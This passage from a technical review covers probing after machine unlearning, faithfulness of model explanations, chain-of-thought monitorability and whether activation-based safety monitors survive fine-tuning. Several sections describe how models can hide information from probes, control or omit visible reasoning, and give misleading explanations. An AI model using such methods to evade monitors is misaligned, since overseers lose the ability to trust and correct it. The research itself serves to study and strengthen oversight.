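| SalUn | 92.6 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 56.5 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 56.9 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 67.2 | 62.3 | 54.7 |

The random-label method trains the network on forgotten images with wrong labels. SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for those images. (Its name refers to the saliency of weights, and it doesn't produce saliency maps.) SCRUB trains the network so that its outputs differ from the original network's on the forgotten classes and match them on the rest. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forgotten classes with ordinary training on the others.

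On CIFAR-10, a probe classified 77.4% of the forgotten images correctly even in a network retrained without that class (second row), so a high score doesn't by itself show that any of the four methods failed. Probe accuracy was about 15 points higher than this baseline after random labels and SalUn, and below it after SCRUB and NegGrad+. For one CIFAR-100 class, probe accuracy was higher in the retrained network than in all the others, including the original.

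Noise may partly explain the odd CIFAR-100 result. The experiment covered only five classes, and the original network's score varied by about 12 points from class to class. A probe can also score higher on this measure by assigning too many images to the forgotten class. That may have happened here, because the probe was 74.1% accurate on the other 99 classes, compared with 76.0% for the retrained network itself.

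The strongest evidence of leftover information comes from Tiny-ImageNet. After 20 classes were removed, the probe reached 30.4% on the retrained network and 54.7% to 57.8% on the four unlearned ones. The retrained network's score is lower here probably because the probe has to tell 20 unfamiliar classes from one another, as well as from the familiar ones.

The gap also depends on the probe. Gao and colleagues tried a simpler one that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average activation. On CIFAR-10, the retrained network's score fell from 77.4% to 47.1%, while SalUn's stayed at 93.7%. The retrained network could separate the forgotten class, but images from that class clustered less tightly than they did after SalUn.

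### Why the output fails while the class stays separable

Gao and colleagues traced the model's failure to predict the forgotten class mainly to the last layer. In a well-trained classifier, the activations for each class cluster around their average. The last layer's weights for that class point in the same direction as this average, once the average over all classes is subtracted from it. After unlearning, the clusters were still there, but the weights for the forgotten class no longer lined up with its cluster.

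For example, if a class's average activation and weights are both (1, 0), its score is 1. If unlearning turns the weights to (−1, 0), the score becomes −1 and the model predicts another class. A new probe only has to turn the weights back to recover the class. Gao and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of NegGrad where the clusters can't move, the best weights for the forgotten class point in exactly the opposite direction from its average activation.

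They then ran several unlearning methods on the output layer alone. With the random-label method on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0% on the forgotten class and 93.4% on the others, compared with 0% and 92.9% when the method could change the whole network. Changing only the output layer left the hidden layers identical to the original model's, so the usual accuracy scores can't show whether unlearning changed the representation.

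A class can also be separable in a network that wasn't trained on it, because the features that distinguish familiar classes often distinguish new ones too. Suppose a network learns to tell cars, ships and horses apart using two features, wheels and large metal sides. Its activations are near (1, 0) for cars, (0, 1) for ships and (0, 0) for horses. A truck has both features, so its activations are near (1, 1). A linear probe that checks whether the two numbers add up to more than 1.5 would recognize every truck, although the network had no trucks in its training data.

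The baseline can be contaminated in a similar way. Gao and colleagues also tested vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet. For the "retrained" baseline, they took the pretrained network and trained it on CIFAR-10 without the forgotten class. A probe still classified 97.7% of that class correctly, compared with 98.2% for the original model. But ImageNet contains many photographs of the same kinds of object, so pretraining had probably already included the class. A fair baseline has to leave the forget set out of every stage of training.

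### What a population of retrained networks adds

Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds differ internally, so an unlearned network shouldn't have to match any particular one. Yong and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 without its airplane class and compared networks produced by seven unlearning methods with all ten.

The probe classified 45.1% of airplanes correctly in a retrained network. In networks unlearned with four of the methods, it classified 70.2% to 83.4% correctly, although those networks themselves recognized almost no airplanes. With SCRUB, it classified 46.0% correctly, nearly the same as in the retrained network. Its accuracy on the nine retained classes was between 96% and 99% in all these cases, so a generally weak probe doesn't explain the low airplane scores.

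Gao and colleagues used the same dataset and the same type of network but got 77.4% for retrained networks. Yong and colleagues removed only airplanes, started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trained the probe for just ten passes through the data. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most, but they make it unsafe to compare a probe score from one study with the baseline from another.

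Matching the baseline on a probe also doesn't mean that a network has the same internal structure as a retrained one. Yong and colleagues measured this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the two networks' patterns of similarity between images:

> CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / ( ‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖ )

Each row of X holds one network's activations for an image, and Y holds the other network's activations for the same images. The similarity score is 1 if the patterns are the same, and rotating the activations doesn't change it. On airplanes, pairs of retrained networks scored 0.78 to 0.84. SCRUB's average score against them was 0.52, lower even than the original network's 0.58. All seven unlearning methods scored outside the retrained networks' range.

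A low CKA score shows that unlearning did something different from retraining, but not that any knowledge of airplanes remains. The lowest score, 0.02, came from the UNSIR method, which damaged the network so badly that its accuracy on the retained classes fell to 27.6%. A probe that scores above the baseline is better evidence that information about the class was left behind.

Two other studies of vision models include a retrained baseline. In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026), probes identified the forgotten class in a COVID-19 dataset 96.2% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, but their accuracy was close to the retrained baseline after UNSIR. In *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026), a probe recovered a forgotten dog class even from the retrained network. For a forgotten image of a piano, the nearest training examples in that network's activations were all other pianos.

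### Traces of memorized text

Comparable baselines are rare for language models. Rupa and Andy (2026) built one for a small transformer in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, as part of a study of whether models forget passages they can recite.

They first worked with Pythia-70M, a small public model that can recite the opening of the MIT software license. They wrote a control in the same style for each memorized passage. For example, the control for the license's opening, "Permission is hereby granted", begins by denying permission. They trained a probe to separate memorized passages from controls and tested it on a pair it hadn't seen, so it couldn't succeed by learning the wording of one passage. They then subtracted the accuracy of a similar probe that separated two sets of unmemorized paraphrases.

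The difference averaged 0.32 across the model's layers. It averaged 0.19 in a copy with random weights, which can't have memorized anything, so more than half of the trained model's average may be unrelated to memorization. The pattern across layers is more informative. In the trained model, the difference peaked at 0.64 in the fourth of six layers, while in the random copy it was largest in the first layer and about zero in the last.

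The model could recite the memorized text without the direction that the probe found. When Rupa and Andy removed that direction from the fourth layer, the difference there fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model kept reciting, and the log-probability of the memorized text fell by at most 0.12 nats per token. A probe that still works after unlearning may therefore have found a trace of memorization that plays little part in producing the text.

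On Pythia-70M, the probe's last-layer accuracy was 93% before unlearning and 86% to 93% afterward, across four published methods. This evidence is weaker than it looks because there were only seven memorized passages and seven controls, so the gap between 86% and 93% is a single error. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels, the best accuracy over five layers still reached 93% in about one run in twenty.

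In the small transformer experiment, a network that had memorized nine target passages was trained to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" network that had never memorized them. The lowest probability it gave to any memorized continuation fell from 0.98 to 0.00003, with almost no loss in general performance. A probe still distinguished the target passages from controls with 92% accuracy in the imitating network, compared with at most 66% in the teacher.

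This is good evidence that a language model can behave like one that never memorized a text and still differ from it internally. But the probe detects only that the model once memorized a passage. It doesn't recover the words, so this is not a leak of the text. Someone might still use the result to argue that the text was in the training data, which matters for privacy and copyright.

### Training against the probe

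To prevent unlearning from succeeding by changing only the output layer, Gao and colleagues replaced the output weights with the average activation of each class, recalculated them after every pass through the data, and let the unlearning method change only the layers below. The method then had to change the activations themselves.

The results varied widely by method. On CIFAR-10, the probe's accuracy after UNSIR fell from 85.3% to 31.2%, below the retrained network's 77.4%. With random labels it fell only from 92.5% to 85.7%, and the network still recognized 80.7% of the forgotten images. According to the paper, the new versions consistently do better on the probe test than retraining does, but its table contradicts this for random labels and SalUn on CIFAR-10 and for most methods with 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes.

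A score below the retrained baseline means the network represents the class worse than one that never learned about it, which is not necessarily better forgetting. That may be desirable for a dangerous capability, but for a privacy request it goes further than undoing the training, and the unusual gap could reveal which class the developer removed. The same applies to ERASE, a method in *Forgotten but Recognizable* that kept recovery near zero for classes the retrained network could still distinguish.

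For language models, Reisizadeh and colleagues proposed PARS, which includes the probes in the unlearning objective:

> forget loss + α · retain loss − (β/k) · (total loss of the best probes at k layers)

Training alternates between two aims. The probes learn to recover the forget set from the activations at four layers, and the model then changes to raise the probes' loss. The forget loss is that of NPO. The table compares the model's outputs before unlearning, after NPO and after PARS, with lower scores meaning less leakage:

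| Test | Original | NPO | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, one answer | 26.7 | 18.6 | 13.0 |
| TOFU, best of 64 | 84.3 | 75.9 | 73.7 |
| MUSE-News questions, one answer | 63.7 | 41.3 | 40.1 |
| MUSE-News questions, best of 64 | 96.4 | 90.9 | 80.6 |

PARS improves on NPO in every row, but repeated sampling still produces high scores. Any forgotten information that reaches the output must also be in the activations, since the output depends on them. So PARS makes the information harder to extract but does not remove all of it.

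The unlearning method PARS may leave a new trace in the model. A standard test of whether a text was in the training data measures how many standard deviations the text's least likely tokens fall below the model's average. On TOFU, the score was −1.8 for the original model, between −3.1 and −6.3 for the other methods, and −104.6 for PARS. Reisizadeh and colleagues count this as much better forgetting. But there is no obvious reason why a model never trained on the text would assign its tokens such low probabilities, and only a model retrained without the text could show what score to expect.

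Probe-geometry alignment (PGA), the method that Rupa and Andy proposed, makes a smaller change. At each chosen layer, it penalizes only the difference that the probe can read:

> λ · average of ( ŵ · (h_memorized − h_control) )²

where ŵ is the probe's direction, which they refit as the model changes. An ordinary training loss protects the model's other abilities. On Pythia-70M, PGA made the memorized text about 26 times less likely per token and raised perplexity on other text only from 191 to 216.

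Afterward, a new probe on the last layer misclassified every left-out passage. This 0% accuracy doesn't show complete erasure, because with two classes, reversing each answer gives 100%. Rupa and Andy therefore report the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is higher. With seven pairs, this correction raises the average score of a probe with no information from 50% to 66%.

Leaving out one pair at a time can also produce such a reversal by itself. Suppose alignment leaves three memorized passages differing from their controls by +1, +1 and −2 along some direction, for an average of zero. With the first pair left out, the other two average −0.5, so the probe places memorized passages on the negative side and gets the first one wrong. The same happens to each of the other two when it is left out. Reversing the answers would give a perfect score on these three passages but wouldn't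 help with a fourth. Testing the reversed probe on memorized passages that PGA never used would show whether it generalizes.

Other probes give clearer evidence that PGA hides information from the kind of probe it trains against. PGA constrains only the last token's activations, and when Rupa and Andy averaged the activations over all tokens, a new linear probe reached 91% to 96% accuracy in the middle layers. They then extended the training to those averages. A linear probe's accuracy fell to 55% in the third layer, about what they would expect by chance, but the best nonlinear probe still reached 79% there, and the linear probe reached 93% in the last layer. In Mistral-7B, accuracy fell to between 50% and 71% at the five layers PGA targeted but was still 88% at another layer.

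## How faithful attributions and self-explanations are after instruction tuning

An attribution method scores each word of a language model's input by its estimated importance to the model's answer. A self-explanation is the model's own written reasons for that answer. If a model labels a film review positive, the attribution might give the word "clear" the highest score, while the self-explanation might say that the review praises the film's sense of purpose. Instruction tuning could easily affect one and not the other, because it teaches a model to write explanations that people like but doesn't use attribution scores.

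Most studies compare a base model with an instruction-tuned one, so they rarely isolate the effect of RLHF.

### Erasing words from the input

The usual test of an attribution on text is to erase the highest-scoring words and measure how much the model's output changes. But the output may change only because the input looks strange, as can happen when pixels are removed from a picture. This is more likely with current language models, which learn mostly from intact text, than with some older ones, which learned to fill gaps in sentences.

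Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, showed that differently tuned models react very differently to such damage. They took the small model Gemma-2b in two versions: a base model that they had fine-tuned to classify the texts in the test, and Google's instruction-tuned version. They called an altered sentence unnatural for a model if the model found it less probable than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the share of altered film reviews that were unnatural, averaged over changes to between 10% and 50% of the tokens:

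| Change to the highest-scoring tokens | Task-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Block attention to them | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| Replace them with a "mask" marker | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Have another language model rewrite them | 1.1% | 1.4% |

The near-zero figures for the task-tuned model could mean that it handles damaged text well, or that narrow fine-tuning has impaired its ability to estimate how probable a sentence is. Either way, an erasure test that compares these two models would partly measure how they respond to damaged text.

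The last row is the solution that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh proposed. They trained a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. The test then works as follows:

1. The attribution method ranks the tokens by how much they favored the model's answer over the runner-up.
2. The editor rewrites the top 10% of tokens, aiming for the runner-up label.
3. If the model's answer doesn't change, the editor rewrites the top 20%, and so on up to 50%.

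A better attribution finds the decisive words sooner, so the editor needs to rewrite less. The table shows the average percentage of tokens it had to rewrite in two sets of film reviews, with lower being better:

| Attribution method | SST-2, task-tuned | SST-2, instruction-tuned | IMDB, task-tuned | IMDB, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 33.5 | 41.4 | 29.1 | 42.1 |
| Erasure of single tokens | 35.5 | 40.8 | 32.7 | 43.1 |
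| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Random order | 44.6 | 44.8 | 43.8 | 45.4 |

Ranking by gradient size beat a random order by 11 to 15 points for the task-tuned model, but by only about 3 for the instruction-tuned model. On a third dataset, of news articles, no method consistently beat a random order for the instruction-tuned model.

These results are weak evidence that instruction tuning makes attributions less faithful, because the comparison doesn't include an untuned base model. The two versions differ both in whether they had practiced the task and in whether they had learned to follow instructions, and the lack of practice might explain the worse results. The 50% limit also compresses the scores, since an answer that never changes counts as 50. Integrated gradients may have done poorly because the calculation was crude, with only five steps along the path from the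 baseline. The results are from 2024, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and they are better evidence about the erasure test than about instruction tuning.

### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

Self-explanations don't rank words, so they need a different test. The counterfactual test inserts a word into the input and checks whether the model's answer changes. If the answer changes, a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the inserted word.

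*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess et al., 2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The model was given a text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and was asked whether the man was outdoors. It answered with 99.8% confidence that the text left this open. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", it answered with 93.8% confidence that the man was outdoors. Its explanation was that he was sweeping the ground, which the original text also said.

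A simple score would be the share of influential words that the explanations mention. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole input every time, so Siegel and colleagues use a correlation, the Phi-CCT, which also counts the words that had no influence. Suppose 100 insertions give these results:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Word changed the answer | 12 | 8 |
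| Word didn't change the answer | 16 | 64 |

The score is the difference between the products of the two diagonals, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

> φ = (12 · 64 − 8 · 16) / √(20 · 80 · 28 · 72) ≈ 0.36

It is 1 if the explanations mention exactly the influential words and 0 if mentions are unrelated to influence. Repeating the input earns nothing.

The score still depends on how much the model writes. Here the explanations mention 60% of the influential words (the hit rate) and 20% of the others (the false-positive rate). If the model wrote less and these rates fell to 40% and 5%, φ would rise to 0.43, even though the explanations would omit most of the influential words. False positives lower φ considerably because influential words are rare. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions changed the Qwen model's answer. At that frequency, the original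 rates of 60% and 20% would give a φ of just 0.12.

### Instruction tuning and the length of explanations

Siegel and colleagues applied the test to 34 base models and 41 instruction-tuned ones, ranging from 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Instruction-tuned models did best on ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, but base models did best on e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

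Explanation length probably accounts for much of this reversal. Base models need examples before they will explain anything, so each prompt contained ten questions with explanations written by people, which the base models imitated. Their explanations were longer than the instruction-tuned models' on ECQA and shorter on e-SNLI. On both datasets, the models that wrote less scored higher, as expected from the arithmetic above.

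When Siegel and colleagues plotted hit rates against false-positive rates, base and instruction-tuned models of the same size often lay on the same curve. Asking an instruction-tuned model to be concise or comprehensive can move it along the curve, so that it mentions more of the influential words but also more irrelevant ones, or fewer of both. Larger models had a better trade-off, but there was no clear sign that instruction tuning improved it.

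The test inserts only adjectives and adverbs, and it checks only whether the explanation contains the inserted word. It therefore misses synonyms, yet counts a mention even when the explanation calls the word irrelevant. Siegel and colleagues also raise a more basic problem. If a question has one natural solution, a model that solves it that way and a model that merely imitates human explanations will write the same thing, so the test can't distinguish them.

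### Evidence that tuned models are more faithful

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) reached a more favorable conclusion about tuning. The researchers used activation patching, which Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to find where a language model stores facts. For each question, they changed a few words so that the right answer changed, then restored the original activation at each token and layer, one at a time, and recorded how much each restoration brought back the model's original answer. They did the same for the model's explanation. The faithfulness score is the cosine similarity between the two maps of these effects, so it is high if the same activations drive both the answer and the explanation.

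They tested three sizes of Gemma 2 on three tasks and compared their score with two older ones. One was a version of the insertion test. The other compares two sets of word scores from SHAP, an attribution method that tries out many combinations of words. The table shows each score before and after tuning, multiplied by 100:

| Task | Parameters | Patching | Insertion test | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
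| CoS-E | 2 billion | 13 → 25 | 14 → 57 | 62 → 74 |
| CoS-E | 9 billion | 18 → 39 | 20 → 57 | 35 → 89 |
| CoS-E | 27 billion | 34 → 37 | 20 → 59 | 40 → 15 |
| e-SNLI | 2 billion | 8 → 11 | 25 → 56 | 65 → 64 |
| e-SNLI | 9 billion | 26 → 41 | 14 → 64 | 37 → 91 |
| e-SNLI | 27 billion | 34 → 39 | 13 → 63 | 62 → 54 |
| ComVE | 2 billion | −6 → 44 | 17 → 28 | 82 → 98 |
| ComVE | 9 billion | 24 → 40 | 23 → 78 | 47 → 91 |
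| ComVE | 27 billion | 39 → 51 | 24 → 81 | 82 → 76 |

The insertion test shows the largest and most consistent gains, but it is the least trustworthy of the three. An explanation passes automatically if none of the inserted words changes the model's answer. Suppose two models each mention 20% of the words that change their answers. Insertions change the first model's answer in 80 cases out of 100, so it passes in 16 of those and in the 20 others, for a score of 36. The second model changes its answer in only 40 cases, so it passes in 8 of those and in the 60 others, for a score of 68. Its score is nearly twice as high, although its explanations are no more faithful. Yeo and colleagues point out this flaw and report that 10% to 70% of the cases for tuned models were automatic passes.

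The patching score rose in all nine pairs, and a steadier answer doesn't inflate it in the same way. But the base models saw three worked examples in each prompt and the tuned models saw none, which could have affected the maps. When SHAP replaced patching, the score fell for all three of the largest models. Yeo and colleagues argue that SHAP is unreliable here because it feeds the model unnatural combinations of words. They may be right, but then the evidence in favor of tuning comes from only one method and one model family.

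Similar maps also don't guarantee that the explanation is true. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence describes two girls in a room with blue curtains, and the question is whether they are in a room with red curtains. The model correctly answered no, but falsely explained that the sentence contained no information about the color of the curtains. This explanation still scored 0.74 out of 1, because the score reflects which activations made the explanation's words likely, not what they mean.

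### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Another way to judge an explanation is to ask whether it helps someone guess what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on this idea. A model might predict that a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess the first model's answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

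> NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is 33%.

For 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was between 11% and 37%. The 7,000 test pairs came mostly from real records about health, income and business, and the two cases in each pair differed in at most two features. This avoids the odd sentences that random insertions produce. Long, vague explanations are also less of a problem, because they raise the gain only if they help the predictor.

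An explanation could help simply because it describes a sensible way to decide such cases. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points in the other four families. These differences are statistically reliable, so a model's own explanations do help more than another model's. But explanations from other models still produced roughly 90% of the gain. If this score rises after tuning, the main reason could therefore be that the model has become better at writing sensible explanations.

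Some explanations were misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation, though they might have guessed some of these wrong without it. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not intervening. When the men and women traded places, it chose to swerve.

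Mayne and colleagues also followed Olmo 3, a model family whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. The gain was flat or fell during pretraining, then rose overall during post-training in both the 7-billion and the 32-billion-parameter models. It reached 34.3% after the last stage of the larger reasoning model. However, a second round of SFT, on ordinary instruction data without reasoning, lowered the gain. Comparing these checkpoints comes much closer to isolating the effect of each stage than comparing base and instruct models. But the final stage rewarded correct answers in areas such as mathematics and programming, not answers that people preferred, so most of the study's evidence about RLHF comes from the DPO stage of one model family.

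### Training a model to mention what influenced it

If instruction tuning improves faithfulness only as a side effect, a developer could try to reward faithfulness directly. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, using reinforcement learning on two 8-billion-parameter models. They inserted into the prompts either random words or hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C." The reward was 1 if the model's explanation mentioned an insertion that influenced its answer or left out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

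The table shows the Phi-CCT before and after training on each kind of insertion. The held-out datasets contained kinds of questions that weren't used in training:

| Insertion | Model | Familiar datasets | Held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Random word | Qwen3-8B | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
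| Hint | Qwen3-8B | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

High scores are easier to reach here than in the earlier study by Siegel and colleagues because half the insertions in these datasets were influential. The gains are still large, and a model that followed a fixed habit, such as always mentioning the hint, would score zero.

The models may have learned when to mention a hint without gaining any insight into their own decisions. A model explaining its answer can see both the hint and its answer, so it could follow the rule "mention the teacher if my answer is the one the teacher suggested." Because the hints always point to wrong answers, a model that gives the suggested answer has usually been swayed by the hint, and the rule would be right most of the time. An outsider who saw only the question and the answer could apply the same rule.

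Random words offer no such clue, and the training hardly helped with them on held-out datasets. This contrast suggests that the model learned to mention hints rather than to recognize what influenced its answers. One could test this directly by giving another model the same question and answer, asking it whether the hint had mattered, and comparing its accuracy with the trained model's.

In one of the paper's examples, an explanation earned the full reward because it mentioned an inserted word, even though it didn't present the word as a reason for the answer. The model had to predict what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. Inserting the word "tutorially" into one option made Llama switch to a different one, that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. After training, the model explained that Remy wouldn't worry about whether the directions were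 accurate or organized in a "tutorially" fashion, which contradicts the answer.

The labels are also a problem, because Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions were influential before training and didn't update the record as the model changed. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the model's decisions drifting toward the old labels. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores use the trained model's decisions or the original ones. If the scores use the original ones, a high score shows that the model has learned what its earlier version would have done.

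Finally, Cheah and colleagues see a sign of a more general skill in Llama's score of 0.178 on a kind of insertion it hadn't trained on. In their text, this is the score for a model trained on random words and tested on hints. In their results table, it is the score for a model trained on hints and tested on random words, while the case described in the text scores 0.057, compared with 0.038 before training. Little seems to have carried over in either case.

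### Reasoning that doesn't appear in the text

The explanations so far were mostly short justifications written for the user. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is longer reasoning that comes before the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading this text as potentially far more effective for catching misbehavior than watching only a model's actions and outputs. But for the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that the chain of thought helped predictors less than the explanation written for the user, perhaps because the chain of thought was about five times as long.

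A chain of thought can reveal only the steps that the model writes down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, November 2026) examined how this depends on training at OpenAI. The paper measured how well models solve problems without visible reasoning, because a model that does this well has less need to write its steps down. It also measured how well models can control what their visible reasoning contains, because a model with that control could hide its steps.

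The two abilities had different origins. Reasoning without visible text improved with some changes in architecture and as the base model got better at predicting text, as measured by lower perplexity. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the visible reasoning. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, since a model that can solve a problem without visible text may still write out its reasoning in full. They nevertheless expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models improve.

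draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and asks all the leading developers to publish their own figures. If the link holds, a new model's written reasoning could leave out more than its predecessor's even if both went through exactly the same safety training.

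## Following a model through training with frozen and refitted probes

Most of the comparisons so far used two checkpoints, one from before a stage of training and one from after it. A developer can save many more during a run and might want to use a probe to find when a property such as honesty starts to change. A frozen probe is fitted at the start and keeps the same weights and threshold throughout. A refitted probe is fitted again at every checkpoint, using the same labeled examples but that checkpoint's activations.

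### What each score measures

At the start the two probes are the same and have some accuracy F₀. Suppose that at a later checkpoint the frozen probe scores F and the refitted one scores R. The frozen probe's loss then splits into two parts:

> F₀ − F = (R − F) + (F₀ − R)

Refitting recovers R − F, while F₀ − R stays lost. These two differences don't reliably measure how much information moved and how much disappeared, respectively.

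A refitted probe can regain its accuracy by using a different cue. Suppose a probe for harmful requests originally relies on the user's apparent intent, and training destroys that information. The refitted probe may do nearly as well by relying on alarming words.

A refitted probe can also lose accuracy when the layer loses no information. In the earlier example of a layer with activations (s, n), swapping the neurons makes only the frozen probe fail. Suppose training instead changes the activations to (s·n, n), where both numbers are still +1 or −1. Multiplying them gives s, so the label is still recoverable, but no linear probe can separate the two labels.

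The frozen score shows whether a monitor installed at the start of training would still work. The refitted score shows whether a probe of this type, with this much data, can find the property at this layer. The gap between them measures how much the old probe has gone out of date.

### Reinforcement learning on code

In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) used both kinds of probe on public checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to write code. Each prompt lists several names, each with a task, then adds distracting text and asks which task belongs to one of the names. Each probe predicts the right task from the model's activations at the end of the question.

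The frozen probe's accuracy fell at every checkpoint, from 0.864 to 0.714. The refitted probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.792, so refitting recovered 0.078 of the 0.150 that the frozen probe had lost, or 52%. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that these numbers don't distinguish rotation of the activations from loss of information.

Even the remaining 0.072 is uncertain. Another analysis used checkpoints from the same release, with ten pairs in each prompt. There, the refitted probe showed no trend over 2,400 training steps, while the model's own accuracy fell from 0.590 to 0.510. The paper doesn't explain why the refitted probe declined in one analysis and not in the other. The second analysis used only 300 prompts, so chance could move an accuracy score by two or three points.

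Probe accuracy can also rise during training. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, it rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT, then leveled off through DPO and reinforcement learning. The model's own errors fell from 194 in 400 prompts to 58 after SFT, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. SFT may have made the model better at keeping track of the pairs. It may also have taught the model to compute its answer by the end of the question, where the probe takes its input. Ravulapalli and Chadha don't claim that SFT created the representation.

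A probe can be right when the model is wrong even if the last step of the network has preserved the answer, as their counterexample shows. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely to be right, and the final activation records which one is. The logit for A is always 0, and the logit for B is −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always chooses A, so it is wrong half the time, and a probe of the activation is right each time the model is wrong. The logits also contain the answer, because B's logit differs between the two cases, but choosing the highest logit ignores that difference.

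A fairer test is to train one classifier on the final activations and another on the logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. They tested the classifiers on the errors of the last pretraining checkpoint and detected no advantage for the activations, but they could have missed one because they had only 20 training examples per answer.

The experiment shows that the scores of frozen and refitted probes can diverge during reinforcement learning. But it rewarded the model for working code and probed its memory of which task goes with which name, so it did not involve safety training or a safety property. A separate test is needed to find out how often the scores diverge for safety monitors.

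### Safety monitors after a model update

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) comes closer. Duan fitted linear probes to the activations of two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, personal information, and high-stakes situations, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models in up to 12 ways, and tested the probes again at six layers, with five versions of each probe, for a total of 2,520 comparisons.

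Some updates used quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model takes less memory. Others used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. The table gives the main results:

| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (8-bit or 4-bit) | −0.0021 | 1.5% | 0% |
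| LoRA | −0.0374 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.0381 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.0571 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantization barely matters, probably because it is designed to preserve the model's computation, while fine-tuning is not. The 2,520 comparisons are far from independent, since they come from only two models and the five versions of each probe shared most of their training data. But the contrast between quantization and fine-tuning appeared in both models.

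Duan calls QLoRA the most damaging update, but the comparison is uneven. The QLoRA row is the only one limited to safety fine-tuning, while the LoRA rows average over safety data, privacy data and general instructions. More than half of the QLoRA comparisons show a drop of at least 0.05.

The damage depended strongly on what the probe was for. Across all updates, a drop of that size appeared in 57% of comparisons for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for telling unsafe requests from similar safe ones. The probes in this last group also still worked fairly well after safety fine-tuning, so training that targets a behavior doesn't necessarily disable the monitor for it.

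A small drop in AUC can come with a larger practical loss. For probes that detect high-stakes situations, the median AUC fell by 0.014. Duan also measured the share of high-stakes prompts these probes caught when limited to false alarms on 1% of ordinary prompts, and the median share fell by 12 percentage points. A monitor that scans millions of conversations would have to work at a low false-alarm rate like this.

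In a sample of 42 cases, refitting the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan concludes that fine-tuning usually moves the information without erasing it. The result fits that conclusion, although some refitted probes might rely on other cues.

### Predicting and repairing the failures

Rechecking every monitor after every update takes labeled data, so Duan tried to predict which ones would fail, using only facts available before the update, such as the probe's layer, its original accuracy and how far apart the two classes were. For a family of updates left out of the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of averages. When only 30% of the monitors were rechecked, choosing them with the predictor caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than choosing them with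 simpler rankings.

It was less useful for a new model, where it improved the correlation by only 0.03. With two models in the study, it could be trained on only one each time. Duan recommends it for deciding what to recheck first, not for certifying that a monitor still works.

The repair needs no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map A from each new activation to the matching old one:

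> A · h_new ≈ h_old

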